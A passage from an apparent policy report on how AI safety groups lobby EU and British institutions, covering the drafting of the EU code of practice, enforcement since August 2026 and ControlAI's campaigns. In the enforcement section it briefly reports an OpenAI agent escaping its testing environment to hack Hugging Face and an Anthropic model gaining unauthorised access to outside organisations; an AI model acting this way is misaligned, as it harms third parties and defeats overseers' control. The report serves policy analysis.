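| Technical standard | European standards bodies | Their members, and the public through national standards bodies | The standards bodies; the Commission can also decline to recognise it | Several years |

Companies follow the Commission's guidelines because they show how it will enforce the law, even though guidelines look like the weakest of these instruments. In its July 2025 guidelines, for example, the Commission said that a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. This threshold affects how many companies the Act covers, but neither MEPs nor governments voted on it.

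If the Commission used a delegated act to raise the compute threshold from 10^25 operations to 10^26, developers of smaller models could escape the heaviest duties. Advocates would have three months, or six with an extension, to persuade 361 MEPs or a qualified majority of governments to block it. This makes a delegated act much harder to block than a law, which fails if either Parliament or the Council declines to approve it.

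The scientific panel can partly make up for a badly set computation threshold. It can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the top tier. The Commission can then put the model in that tier by its own decision, however little computation went into training it. Campaigners who want the panel to issue an alert can send evidence to its experts.

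The Commission used an implementing act to set out how it would enforce the Act against model developers. *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that national officials would discuss the procedures on 15 December 2025. The public could comment on a draft only from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (CMS, 2026). The committee of national officials supported the final text, on which MEPs had no vote, and the Commission adopted it on 20 July. An advocate with a contact in a national ministry could have started work nearly three months before the public consultation opened.

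Technical standards could eventually matter more than any of these, because the Act presumes that a company following a recognised standard complies with the law. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies, writes the AI standards. Only 9% of its members come from civil society, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Standards work takes years of technical meetings, which few campaign groups can afford to attend. In March 2025, datenrecht.ch expected standards for general-purpose models to be available from August 2027. Until then, most developers rely on the code of practice.

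### Drafting the code of practice

In autumn 2024, the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it.

Some of these experts already shared the concerns of AI safety advocates. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the group on technical measures, had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, worked at the research institute GovAI. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the governance group, was a former MEP. Safety groups probably gained more from having sympathetic experts write the text than they could from any comment they submitted on it.

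About 1,000 participants, including companies, academics, publishers and campaign groups, could give feedback on the AI Code of Practice, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). The chairs published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) in mid-November, after receiving nearly 430 submissions, and gave participants two weeks to respond. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) asked them to rate each measure and promised that the final code would reflect their submissions "as far as possible".

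The second draft appeared on 19 December and the third in March 2025, with comments due by the end of that month. The chairs then finished the code in private and missed the Act's deadline of 2 May. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, three weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply.

The drafts became less prescriptive. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) proposed numerical indicators of compliance, such as whether companies had defined an unacceptable level for 100% of the risks they had identified. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all the indicators and made the reporting commitments more precise. This probably made the code harder to monitor, because an outsider can check a percentage more easily than a long report.

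### Outside testing returns

The chairs revived the outside testing that negotiators had dropped from the AI Act in 2023. Their first draft said companies would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", carried out by the AI Office or suitable third parties. The chairs also asked participants when such testing would be unnecessary, and how to allow for a shortage of qualified testers.

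Microsoft opposed requiring external testing. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), it argued that the Act explicitly lets developers choose between internal and external testing, so a code meant to help them comply shouldn't remove that choice. It also said that few outside experts could assess these risks and that nobody had settled how to judge whether their tests were valid. Microsoft suggested that the code encourage rather than require an outside assessment, and only when the model posed more risk than existing ones, the company lacked the expertise to assess it, and qualified outsiders were available.

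Microsoft's legal argument is fairly strong, because a recital of the Act allows internal testing. The condition about expertise is much weaker, because a company with excellent staff can still have a commercial reason to interpret its own results generously, and outside testing exists to guard against that.

The final safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies to use independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company can do without them if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and still couldn't find anyone qualified. These exceptions resemble two of Microsoft's conditions, but Microsoft wanted outside testing to be optional. The exceptions may not be due to Microsoft, since the chairs had raised both problems in their first draft.

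The code's commitment to outside assessment is probably the clearest gain safety advocates have made since the Act passed. The Future of Life Institute had been asking for outside assessment since 2022, and Parliament, the Council and the trilogue had all left it out. But only companies that sign the code have promised to do it. A company can refuse to sign, test its own models and still argue that it has complied with the Act.

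### The list of systemic risks

The first draft named six systemic risks that companies would have to assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of AI to automate AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft merged automated AI research into "loss of human oversight", which left five. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks for companies to consider, and the final code kept the remaining four.

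Safety advocates therefore got the risks they cared about most into every draft. Loss of control stayed in with little visible opposition, even though it could easily have looked too speculative for an official document.

Rights groups did badly in the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Seven MEPs who had negotiated the Act complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights. De La Feld (2025) reported in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* that Reporters Without Borders left the process.

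Google and Microsoft had both asked, in identical wording, for discrimination to become an optional item on the list, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. The chairs made that change in the next draft, which is the best evidence that lobbying altered the list.

The Act's wording could also plausibly explain why discrimination was taken off the list. It says a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a simple hiring program can discriminate as badly as a frontier model. The chairs had included this test in their second draft, which still listed discrimination. Microsoft then argued for removing manipulation on much the same grounds, but the chairs refused, so they weren't simply accepting all of the company's requests.

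| Who asked | Request | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Outside assessment of the most capable models | Largely, for companies that sign |
| Microsoft | Make outside assessment optional | No |
| Microsoft | Make manipulation an optional risk | No |
| Google and Microsoft | Make discrimination an optional risk | Yes |
| Rights groups | Require companies to assess risks to fundamental rights | Mostly not |

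Companies fought hardest over copyright. Someone at a non-profit working on AI governance told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had also resisted outside evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Safety groups may have benefited, because a developer with limited goodwill in Brussels would rather use it to defend its use of training data than to oppose an evaluation it may already be paying for.

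### Did companies have privileged access?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused the Commission of giving technology companies "structural advantages" in the drafting. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, and 15 American companies reportedly made up nearly half of those invited. Other participants attended large online meetings where they could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. They could submit questions beforehand, vote on each other's questions and react with emojis. Campaign groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were possible.

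The Commission denied this. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels".

The second half of that reply is hard to reconcile with the chairs' first draft, which lists "responses from the provider workshop" among its sources. A better defence would have been that the Act treats developers differently. It lets the AI Office invite them to help draw up a code, while civil society may only "support the process". Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, one of the safety groups involved, called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Commission had included civil society without having to. Google, however, complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers.

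The two groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, had worked with Microsoft to spread Microsoft's AI assistant in French companies. A professor of public management told the groups that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest. In June 2025 the groups planned a complaint to the European Ombudswoman, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The Ombudswoman can investigate and publicly criticise the Commission, but can't cancel a code.

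Late that month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a similar charge in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They said the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access in the final weeks of drafting. Oueslati worked for The Future Society, a safety group with an interest in the outcome, but the complaint is plausible because a voluntary code achieves little if the biggest developers refuse to sign it. Meta had already threatened not to sign, and no campaign group could make a comparable threat.

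Companies could also go through national governments, whose officials sit on the AI Board. *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in Germany's Lobbyregister, shows that Microsoft sent its paper on the third draft to the economy ministry in Berlin on 8 April 2025, after the deadline for comments in Brussels. It was one of seven papers on the AI Act that Microsoft sent to German ministries between December 2024 and October 2025. A small group that put all its effort into the official survey would have missed this route.

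### Who signed

Industry groups had mixed reactions to the final code. CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, said in its statement *AI Act* (2025) that the code "still imposes a disproportionate burden". The software association BSA (2025) welcomed better protection for trade secrets and more flexibility.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the whole code by September 2026. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had helped turn France and Germany against binding rules in 2023, signed too. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and none of the leading Chinese developers is on the list.

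A company that signs the code can show more simply that it has complied with the Act. Meta, which didn't sign, has to show this by other means and can expect more questions from the AI Office. If the Commission gave the code general validity, it might provoke a legal challenge over the parts that go beyond the Act.

Companies that signed the code also have a continuing advantage over everyone else. They have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply it. Campaign groups are not members, but the most important arguments about what makes an outside evaluator "qualified" or "independent" may well take place there.

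### Enforcement since August 2026

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

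The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the implementing act of July 2026, gives those staff broad powers. The Commission can demand as much access to a model as the company's own employees have, including access to its source code and weights. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging, so that the company can't watch the tests and learn how to pass them. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if the model risks serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act.

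Developers still don't need approval before releasing a model, but this comes closer to a pre-release test than anything in the 2023 drafts of the law. These rules depend on 36 people noticing a problem in time, whereas an approval system would keep a model off the market until it passed.

Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes three ways for outsiders to report problems: a public complaint form, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a separate channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. Only those companies have a right to give their views before the Commission closes proceedings that began with their complaint. A safety group can file a complaint, but the Commission doesn't have to consult it before dropping the case.

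Safety researchers can also apply to evaluate models for the Commission. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the past year. This is sensible, but the code also requires companies to hire outside evaluators. Few are available, and each contract could make an evaluator less suitable to work for the Commission.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) says the requests went to more than 30 companies but dates them to 1 September. The August date is more likely to be right, because Mätzler's firm represents developers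 in their dealings with the AI Office.

The AI Office also faced a harder case after two incidents over the summer. Shortly before the Office's enforcement powers took effect, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Separately, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, one of the Act's two rapporteurs, complained that the EU had learned of the first incident from a company's blog post. On 11 September, Regnier told journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

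In October the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. No public fine or recall had followed by early December.

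Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Most of its duties concern models on the EU market, whereas OpenAI's agent was still in a test. But the Commission can argue that the Act applies by pointing to the word "development", which negotiators added to the Act's sources of risk in December 2023. If it does, that word could be one of the most valuable that safety advocates got from the trilogue.

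### British regulations

British ministers also fill in the details of a law after it passes, usually through regulations that a department's lawyers write under powers in an Act. Parliament then considers the regulations under one of two procedures. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve them. Under the negative procedure, they stand unless either House votes against them, normally within 40 days. In nearly all cases, neither House can amend them.

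Parliament hardly ever rejects statutory instruments. Between 1950 and the mid-2010s, the two Houses together rejected roughly one in ten thousand. The Commons last rejected one in 1979. The Lords does so slightly more often, as in 2007, when peers narrowly voted down an order that would have allowed a "super-casino" in Manchester, and the plan was soon abandoned. But peers know that rejecting regulations is a drastic step for an unelected House, so they mostly settle for a motion of regret, which does not stop the regulations.

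A vote on regulations is therefore almost useless to an advocate who wants to change one sentence. The best time for advocates to request a change is while officials are still writing the text, before ministers lay it before Parliament. They can meet those officials or reply to a consultation, if there is one.

Safety groups may soon have a chance to influence the regulations planned under the AI clause in the British government's cyber security bill, because ministers intend to consult industry on them. If the bill becomes law, the regulations could settle which developers ministers may inspect, what counts as an incident and what tests a company has to run. Safety groups should probably ask now for the consultation to be public, because if ministers consult only industry, the groups will be able to comment only once the regulations are finished.

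### What a reply can change at the AI Security Institute

The consultation matters more because the AI Security Institute has no rules to comment on. The institute has over 100 technical specialists, nearly three times as many as the AI Office's evaluation unit, but companies choose whether to let it test their models. Narayan told MPs that keeping access to the latest models, such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, took weeks of talks in the autumn of 2026, some of them at a gathering of AI companies hosted by the King.

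If a safety group persuaded the institute that it needed a month with each model and access to the weights, the institute would still have to ask the developer, which could refuse. If the institute found something alarming, it could warn the company and ministers but could not delay the release. The group could at best improve the institute's methods. Better tests may influence what companies and other governments do, but they don't place a duty on developers.

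The Commission can order a company to hand over a model but has few people to examine it. Britain's AI Security Institute has the staff to do this work, but it relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. British regulations could require developers to cooperate with the institute's tests, at least after an incident.

### Do consultation replies change rules?

There is better academic evidence about influence on laws than about influence on the rules that follow them. In *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013), Heike Klüver compared what interest groups asked for in consultations on 56 Commission proposals with what the Commission and legislators then did. A group's own resources mattered less than the combined strength of everyone on its side of the issue. Groups did better when their side supplied more information, represented more citizens and had more economic power. A safety group can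 therefore expect little from a consultation reply, however good, unless others ask for the same thing.

The code of practice fits this reasonably well. The European Commission said in *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) that it based the draft's improvements on feedback. Google and Microsoft got what they wanted on discrimination when they asked together. But outside testing stayed in the code despite strong opposition, probably because the chairs believed in it, and a consultation reply can't substitute for the chairs' support.

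Britain's consultation on copyright and AI, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, drew about 11,500 responses. Only around 3% of those who answered the online questions supported the opt-out system that the government preferred. The replies made it much harder for ministers to claim that the system was a compromise both sides could accept, though ministers also faced other pressure to abandon it.

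British law also gives consultations some force that the AI Office's process lacked. Courts expect ministers to consult while they can still change their minds, to give people enough information and time, and to consider the replies conscientiously. In 2007 Greenpeace persuaded the High Court that the government's consultation on new nuclear power stations had been seriously flawed and unlawful. Ministers had to consult again, and in January 2008, after the second consultation, they announced that they would support new nuclear stations.

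## Taking a tactic from one system to the other

If ministers decide what becomes law in London, while several institutions bargain over it in Brussels, a tactic designed for one capital should work less well in the other. Nobody has tested this directly on AI safety groups, but political scientists have studied for more than twenty years how interest groups choose tactics and when they win. ControlAI has also taken its British campaign to Canada and Germany, which allows a rough comparison.

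### Institutions, issues or resources?

In *Insiders versus Outsiders* (2016), Andreas Dür and Gemma Mateo argue that the type of group explains most of the differences in lobbying. Business groups contact decision-makers directly, have good access to the executive, and get their way when it is hard to mobilise the public. Citizen groups put more effort into public campaigns, find legislators easier to reach, and have most influence on issues that suit such a campaign. Their earlier *Gaining access or going public?* (2013) used surveys of national associations in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Latvia and Spain, but not Britain. It found a similar divide, which was widest among richer groups.

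If this theory is right, a safety group should lobby in much the same way wherever it works. ControlAI fits the theory, since it has mostly approached backbenchers while companies met ministers. The safety groups in Brussels fit it less well. The Future of Life Institute and The Future Society are citizen groups by this definition, but they write articles for laws and comment on technical drafts, as an insider would.

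Pieter Bouwen's *Corporate Lobbying in the European Union* suggests why. It treats access as a trade in which lobbyists supply information that an institution needs. The Commission mainly wants technical expertise, because it drafts the proposals. Parliament wants to know what would suit Europe as a whole, and governments in the Council want to know what would suit their own country. Bouwen went on to compare companies, associations and consultants in *Exchanging access goods for access* (2004). The 41 interviews about Parliament's economic affairs committee did not fully support the theory, because national associations had about as much access as European ones, though companies and consultants had much less than either. Bouwen studied businesses, but a safety group could apply the same lesson by offering the AI Office its knowledge of model evaluations and telling a ministry in Rome what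 a testing duty would do for Italy.

Institutions also affect how groups combine private meetings with public campaigns, as Beyers (2004) found in *Voice and Access*. Beyers's 2002 working paper reported that most groups did both, and that the European Parliament, and to some extent the Council, attracted a lot of public campaigning. Christine Mahoney interviewed 149 people about 47 issues in the United States and the EU for *Brussels Versus the Beltway*. Mahoney later said that "the institutional context is more important in driving behavior" than culture, according to the University of Virginia. Weiler and Brändli (2015), in *Inside vs. Outside Lobbying*, compared Switzerland, where referendums are common, with Germany, where they are rare. Swiss cause groups used direct contact with politicians more than German ones did, but industry groups and unions showed no such difference. Swiss politicians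 have good reason to listen early to a group that could force a referendum later.

These studies mostly explain which tactics groups choose. Their success seems to depend more on the issue. In *The contextual nature of lobbying*, Klüver (2011) found that the success of 2,696 groups in the EU varied with how much attention an issue received and the size of each side's coalition. The characteristics of individual groups had no systematic effect.

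*Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) found that business did worse than citizen groups, especially when an issue was controversial and Parliament had full powers. It covered 1,043 companies, associations and other organisations on 112 disputed issues, in 70 laws the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. But it measured success against the existing law. Citizen groups usually wanted new regulation and business usually opposed it, so business was likely to lose whenever a proposal passed, as most do. The study also leaves out issues on which business stopped the Commission from proposing anything. A mandatory pre-release test is currently one of those issues, so the result offers safety groups little reassurance.

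Eising (2007) concluded that research on access has to consider institutions, resources and strategy together. That seems right, but it makes the claim about tactics hard to test. None of these studies follows the same tactic in both London and Brussels. *The lobbying success of citizen and economic groups*, a survey, includes Britain but compares it with Denmark. Its distinction between getting politicians to notice a problem and changing their decisions is useful because ControlAI has done much better at the first than the second.

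### Legislators' signatures

A list of signatures works in Westminster if enough people from the governing party sign it to make ministers worry about opposition from their own side. It works best when ministers face a vote they can't avoid, as they did over disability benefits in 2025.

Signatures have also worked in Brussels. Until 2017 MEPs could sign written declarations, which Parliament sent to the other institutions if a majority of members signed. In 2010 a majority signed one about ACTA, an international agreement on counterfeiting and online piracy that governments were negotiating in secret. In July 2012 Parliament rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. Large street protests the previous winter probably did more than the signatures, but the declaration had already shown that many MEPs were uneasy.

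MEPs could block ACTA by themselves because the EU could not join it without their consent. Signatures might also help win a testing duty, but that is an inference and does not look very likely, because the Commission would have to propose the duty and governments would have to agree to it. An advocate with 361 willing MEPs would do better to ask them to vote for a formal request to the Commission, which has promised to answer such requests with legislation.

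### Ready-made legal text

Giving legislators draft legal text works where they can propose amendments but have few staff to write them. In Brussels, the text also has to reach a negotiator in time, as the Future of Life Institute's draft articles on general-purpose AI did in 2022.

British advocates already use this tactic. Alex Sobel drafted his clause on shutting down data centres with ControlAI's input, according to lgonza. A compromise in the European Parliament can include a lobbyist's sentence almost unchanged, but government lawyers write nearly every clause that passes at Westminster. When ministers added AI to their cyber security bill, they wrote a clause with different powers from Sobel's.

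A lobbyist's expertise may transfer between Brussels and London better than the legal wording it supports. Across 50 policy issues in five West European countries, groups that supplied expert information were more likely to succeed. A Brussels lobbyist who moved to London should therefore probably spend less time on wording and more on showing officials that current powers leave a gap. This is an inference, since nobody has compared the same clause in both places.

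### Voters and the media

An MP represents one constituency, so a few hundred angry letters can come from voters the MP needs. Most MEPs owe their seats to their place on a party's regional or national list, so letters from one town are less of a threat. On this reasoning, public pressure should work better in London.

The evidence from Brussels is more mixed. De Bruycker and Beyers (2018) studied 78 EU proposals in *Lobbying strategies and success*, using media coverage and more than 200 interviews. They found that public campaigning was no more or less effective than private lobbying overall. Campaigning publicly helped when a group's position had popular support in the media and the group worked in a coalition. De Bruycker (2016) wrote in *David and Goliath in Brussels* that a group with an unpopular position is generally better off lobbying behind the scenes.

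Public support alone is not enough either. More than five million people signed a petition against the EU's copyright directive, which they feared would force websites to filter what users uploaded. The European Parliament passed it anyway in March 2019, by 348 votes to 274. In October 2025, Denmark dropped a planned Council vote on scanning private messages for child abuse material after politicians received a large number of emails and Germany announced it would not support the plan. That campaign needed to persuade only enough governments to block a law, while the copyright campaign needed a majority of MEPs.

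Both campaigns were trying to stop something, whereas safety groups want to create a new duty. They would need public pressure to move the Commission, then Parliament, and then most governments. No AI safety group has yet shown that it can do this. In De Bruycker and Beyers's terms, safety groups may also have to choose which message to publicise, because it is easier to build a coalition around a testing duty than around a ban on superintelligence.

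### Consultation replies

Answering consultations is probably the easiest of the four tactics to transfer. It works in both Westminster and Brussels if officials haven't made up their minds and other organisations ask for the same thing. Advocates have seen it work with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models and with Britain's consultation on copyright.

The difficulty in London is getting a consultation at all. The Commission usually has to hold one before it proposes an important law, but British ministers can decline to write an AI bill, leaving nothing to comment on. A group from Brussels that is best at responding to consultations may have no use for that skill for a year, then need it urgently for eight weeks. It is reasonable to assume that Whitehall officials also notice when fifty organisations make the same request, but Klüver measured the advantage of large coalitions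 only in the EU.

### ControlAI in Canada and Germany

Canada is a good place to test the signature campaign because its Parliament resembles Britain's. In both, ministers sit in the legislature, parties whip their members, and the government controls most of the timetable. One person, Samuel, has run ControlAI's campaign in Canada since July 2025 and has described it under the name Ishual.

| | Canada | Germany |
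|---|---|---|
| Staff | One | One |
| Briefings | Over 200, to more than 135 lawmakers, by November 2026 | No separate figure; over 100 lawmakers in Canada and Germany together by March 2026 |
| Hearings | A series on AI risk and superintelligence | None reported |
| Signatures | Over 40 parliamentarians | No total reported |
| Policy result | None reported | None reported |

Ishual (2026) gives the Canadian figures in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, and Andrea reports the hearings and the combined total. Both writers work for ControlAI. Most of the combined total was probably Canadian, because lgonza credits the Canadian campaign alone with about 100 lawmakers in its first nine months.

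It is impressive that one person in Canada met almost a third of the national parliament. The 40 signatures gathered there in 17 months also roughly match the rate per employee in Britain, where about three staff recruited 125 parliamentarians in 16 months. The Canadian statement asks for more, because ControlAI wants Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, while its original British statement asks only for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

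However, a single party may account for much of the total. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, which won 22 seats in the 2025 election. If the count includes all of them, about half the signatures came from one decision. This suggests that strong party discipline can help a campaign as well as hinder it. Other signatories include two former ministers, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault. In Britain, too, MPs who have lost a ministerial job are more willing to depart from their leaders' line.

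Miotti, Samuel and several allies from other organisations appeared before Canadian MPs at the hearings. The Liberal government lacked a majority when the hearings began, which may have given opposition members more influence over what committees discussed. The British tactic drew plenty of attention in Canada, as it had at home, but neither country has a law against superintelligence. Canadian ministers have not publicly promised to negotiate a ban.

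Germany would be a more interesting test, but there is little to report. It is usually governed by a coalition, whose partners negotiate a written programme before taking office. The coalition formed in 2025 had 328 of the 630 seats in the Bundestag, so 13 rebels could have defeated one of its bills, whereas the government in the House of Commons could have been defeated only by 84. They would have needed the far right to vote with them, which most German politicians try to avoid.

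A German campaign could also influence EU law. Under the constitution, the Bundestag can give its opinion on an EU proposal, and the government has to take that opinion into account in negotiations. If the coalition partners disagree, Germany usually abstains in the Council, which counts as a vote against. Persuading just one party might therefore help block an EU law, but advocates of a testing duty would need to persuade both. ControlAI has not reported trying this route, so the route's value is an inference from the rules.

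### Lobbying and charity rules

The EU set up its Transparency Register in 2011 (Voltolini, 2013). It covers companies and campaign groups that lobby for themselves and consultants who lobby for clients. They must register before meeting a commissioner or getting a pass to Parliament. Campaign groups must also disclose their budgets and main donors. Commissioners, senior officials and MEPs publish many of their meetings, so a small group can see whom a company has met and ask for its own meeting. The system covers much less of the lobbying of national governments, which French and German start-ups used to influence the AI Act in 2023.

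Britain's lobbying register covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for paying clients, so in-house lobbyists at Google or ControlAI don't have to join. lgonza found 12 AI organisations on the register with named consultants. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each used three firms and Google used two, but their in-house teams did not appear. Advocates in London therefore depend more on ministers' meeting records, which departments publish months later.

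The limits British charity law puts on campaigning surprise people who arrive from Brussels. A charity may campaign to change the law if that serves its charitable purpose, but changing the law can't be its purpose, and it can't support a party or candidate. A public safety charity could ask for model testing, but an organisation that exists only to get Parliament to ban superintelligence would probably not get charitable status or the tax relief that comes with it. Germany can be strict too. In 2019 its highest tax court ruled against Attac, a group that campaigns on globalisation, because much of its political campaigning did not count as charitable.

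Other British rules apply in the year before a general election. A group must register with the Electoral Commission if it spends more than £10,000 on activity that could reasonably be seen as trying to influence votes, even if it never names a party. The Commission fined Greenpeace £30,000 for failing to register before the 2015 election. Publishing a list of MPs who support a ban is normally harmless, but sending it to their constituents during that year might count. If the prime minister calls an early election, part of that year has already passed, and the group may have to account for money it has already spent.

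### A three-person team for 24 months

In the illustrative plan below, a donor pays for three people in each capital from January 2027 to December 2028. Each team wants a law requiring developers to test frontier models before release, and each has 72 staff-months, or 18 per half-year.

| Period | London | Brussels |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2027 | 12 on Labour MPs; 6 on drafting a clause and lobbying for a place in the King's Speech | 12 on the next version of the code of practice; 6 on officials in Lithuania and Greece |
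| July–December 2027 | 12 on Labour MPs; 6 on the regulations under the cyber security bill | 9 on the code; 9 on finding allies among companies and consumer groups |
| January–June 2028 | 12 on MPs who might amend a suitable bill; 6 on ministers and their advisers | 12 on evidence for the Commission's evaluation of the AI Act; 6 on ministries in Berlin, Paris and Rome |
| July–December 2028 | 18 on party manifestos for an election due by August 2029 | 9 on manifestos for the June 2029 European elections; 9 on MEPs who might request a law |

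The London team spends 36 staff-months on MPs. ControlAI's British staff managed about 3.3 meetings per staff-month. At that rate, the team would hold about 120 meetings and, with ControlAI's conversion rate of 48.5%, gain about 58 supporters. That is fewer than the 84 Labour rebels needed to defeat the government, even if every supporter were a Labour MP willing to rebel. At Samuel's Canadian rate of about 12 briefings a month, the team could hold more than 400 in the same time, enough to brief each of Labour's roughly 247 backbenchers at least once. At either rate, the team could meet most of the MPs it needs. It would be harder to get ministers to introduce a suitable bill and to make MPs care enough to rebel over it.

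If ministers did agree, they could act quickly. They tabled the AI clause in their cyber security bill only a week before peers debated it. So the London team could get a testing duty within the 24 months, but it could also use all 72 staff-months without getting one.

The Brussels team is less likely to achieve nothing, but it almost certainly couldn't get the duty in time. The AI Act took about three years from proposal to final vote, and there is no proposal yet for mandatory testing. If the Commission made one in January 2028 and the negotiations took as long, the law would pass in early 2031. The team could more realistically get the AI Office to remove some of the exceptions to outside testing in the code of practice, but that change would affect only companies that signed the code. The team would also have to choose which of the 27 governments to focus on, because spending just one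 month on each would take more than a third of its time.

The election rules would affect the London team's last six months. If the election took place in August 2029, the regulated year would begin in August 2028, just as the team turned to the manifestos. The rules would not cover private meetings with manifesto writers, but they might cover a public campaign comparing the parties' AI policies.

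### Does procedure matter less than attention and money?

The best argument against focusing on procedure is that the same procedure often produces opposite results. Baroness Kidron won five votes in the House of Lords on AI and copyright but got only two reports. A year later, under the same rules, ministers wrote a clause on AI into their cyber security bill before peers had voted on the subject. The European Parliament's procedure also stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, but MEPs wrote rules for foundation models after ChatGPT came out. On this view, advocates should wait for public attention, raise enough money to be ready for it, and worry less about which committee meets when.

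The events of September 2026 support it. On 8 September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and said people in the industry feared that AI could "kill us all". The next day Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said that solutions existed and that his government was following the situation closely, according to The Canadian Press's *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026). By 17 September the agency had published *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026), which explained a "heated global debate". Samuel had been briefing Canadian lawmakers for more than a year, but the minister responded publicly to the resignation within a day.

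On six EU climate issues, groups with more economic resources were also more likely to get what they wanted, as were groups with public opinion on their side. *Lobbying Success in the United States and the European Union* (Mahoney, 2007) argues that explaining who wins requires considering institutions, the issue and the group itself. A company that can employ staff in London, Brussels and Berlin can choose whichever procedure suits it, so procedure itself may favour wealthier groups.

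But attention doesn't determine how politicians respond. That same September, a Commission spokesman could threaten to recall AI models because the Commission had gained that power a month earlier. British ministers had no such power, but in October they added their AI clause to a cyber security bill already in progress. The minister in Ottawa offered reassurance.

A better test is one demand that received a lot of attention in both systems at about the same time. Kidron wanted developers to disclose the copyrighted work they had trained on. MEPs had asked for something similar in June 2023, and the AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In both cases one chamber supported disclosure, artists campaigned for it, and much the same companies opposed it. The European Parliament could have rejected the whole law, so governments had to bargain with it. The Lords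 could also have let the government's data bill fall, but most peers thought they had no right to, and the Commons majority waited for them to give way.

The two cases differ in more than procedure. British ministers were trying to attract AI investment. Kidron also had to add disclosure to a bill about sharing data, whereas MEPs had added it to a law that already regulated developers. The European duty is also weaker than what she asked for. The required summary doesn't have to list individual works, and copyright owners have complained that it contains too little information for them to enforce their rights.
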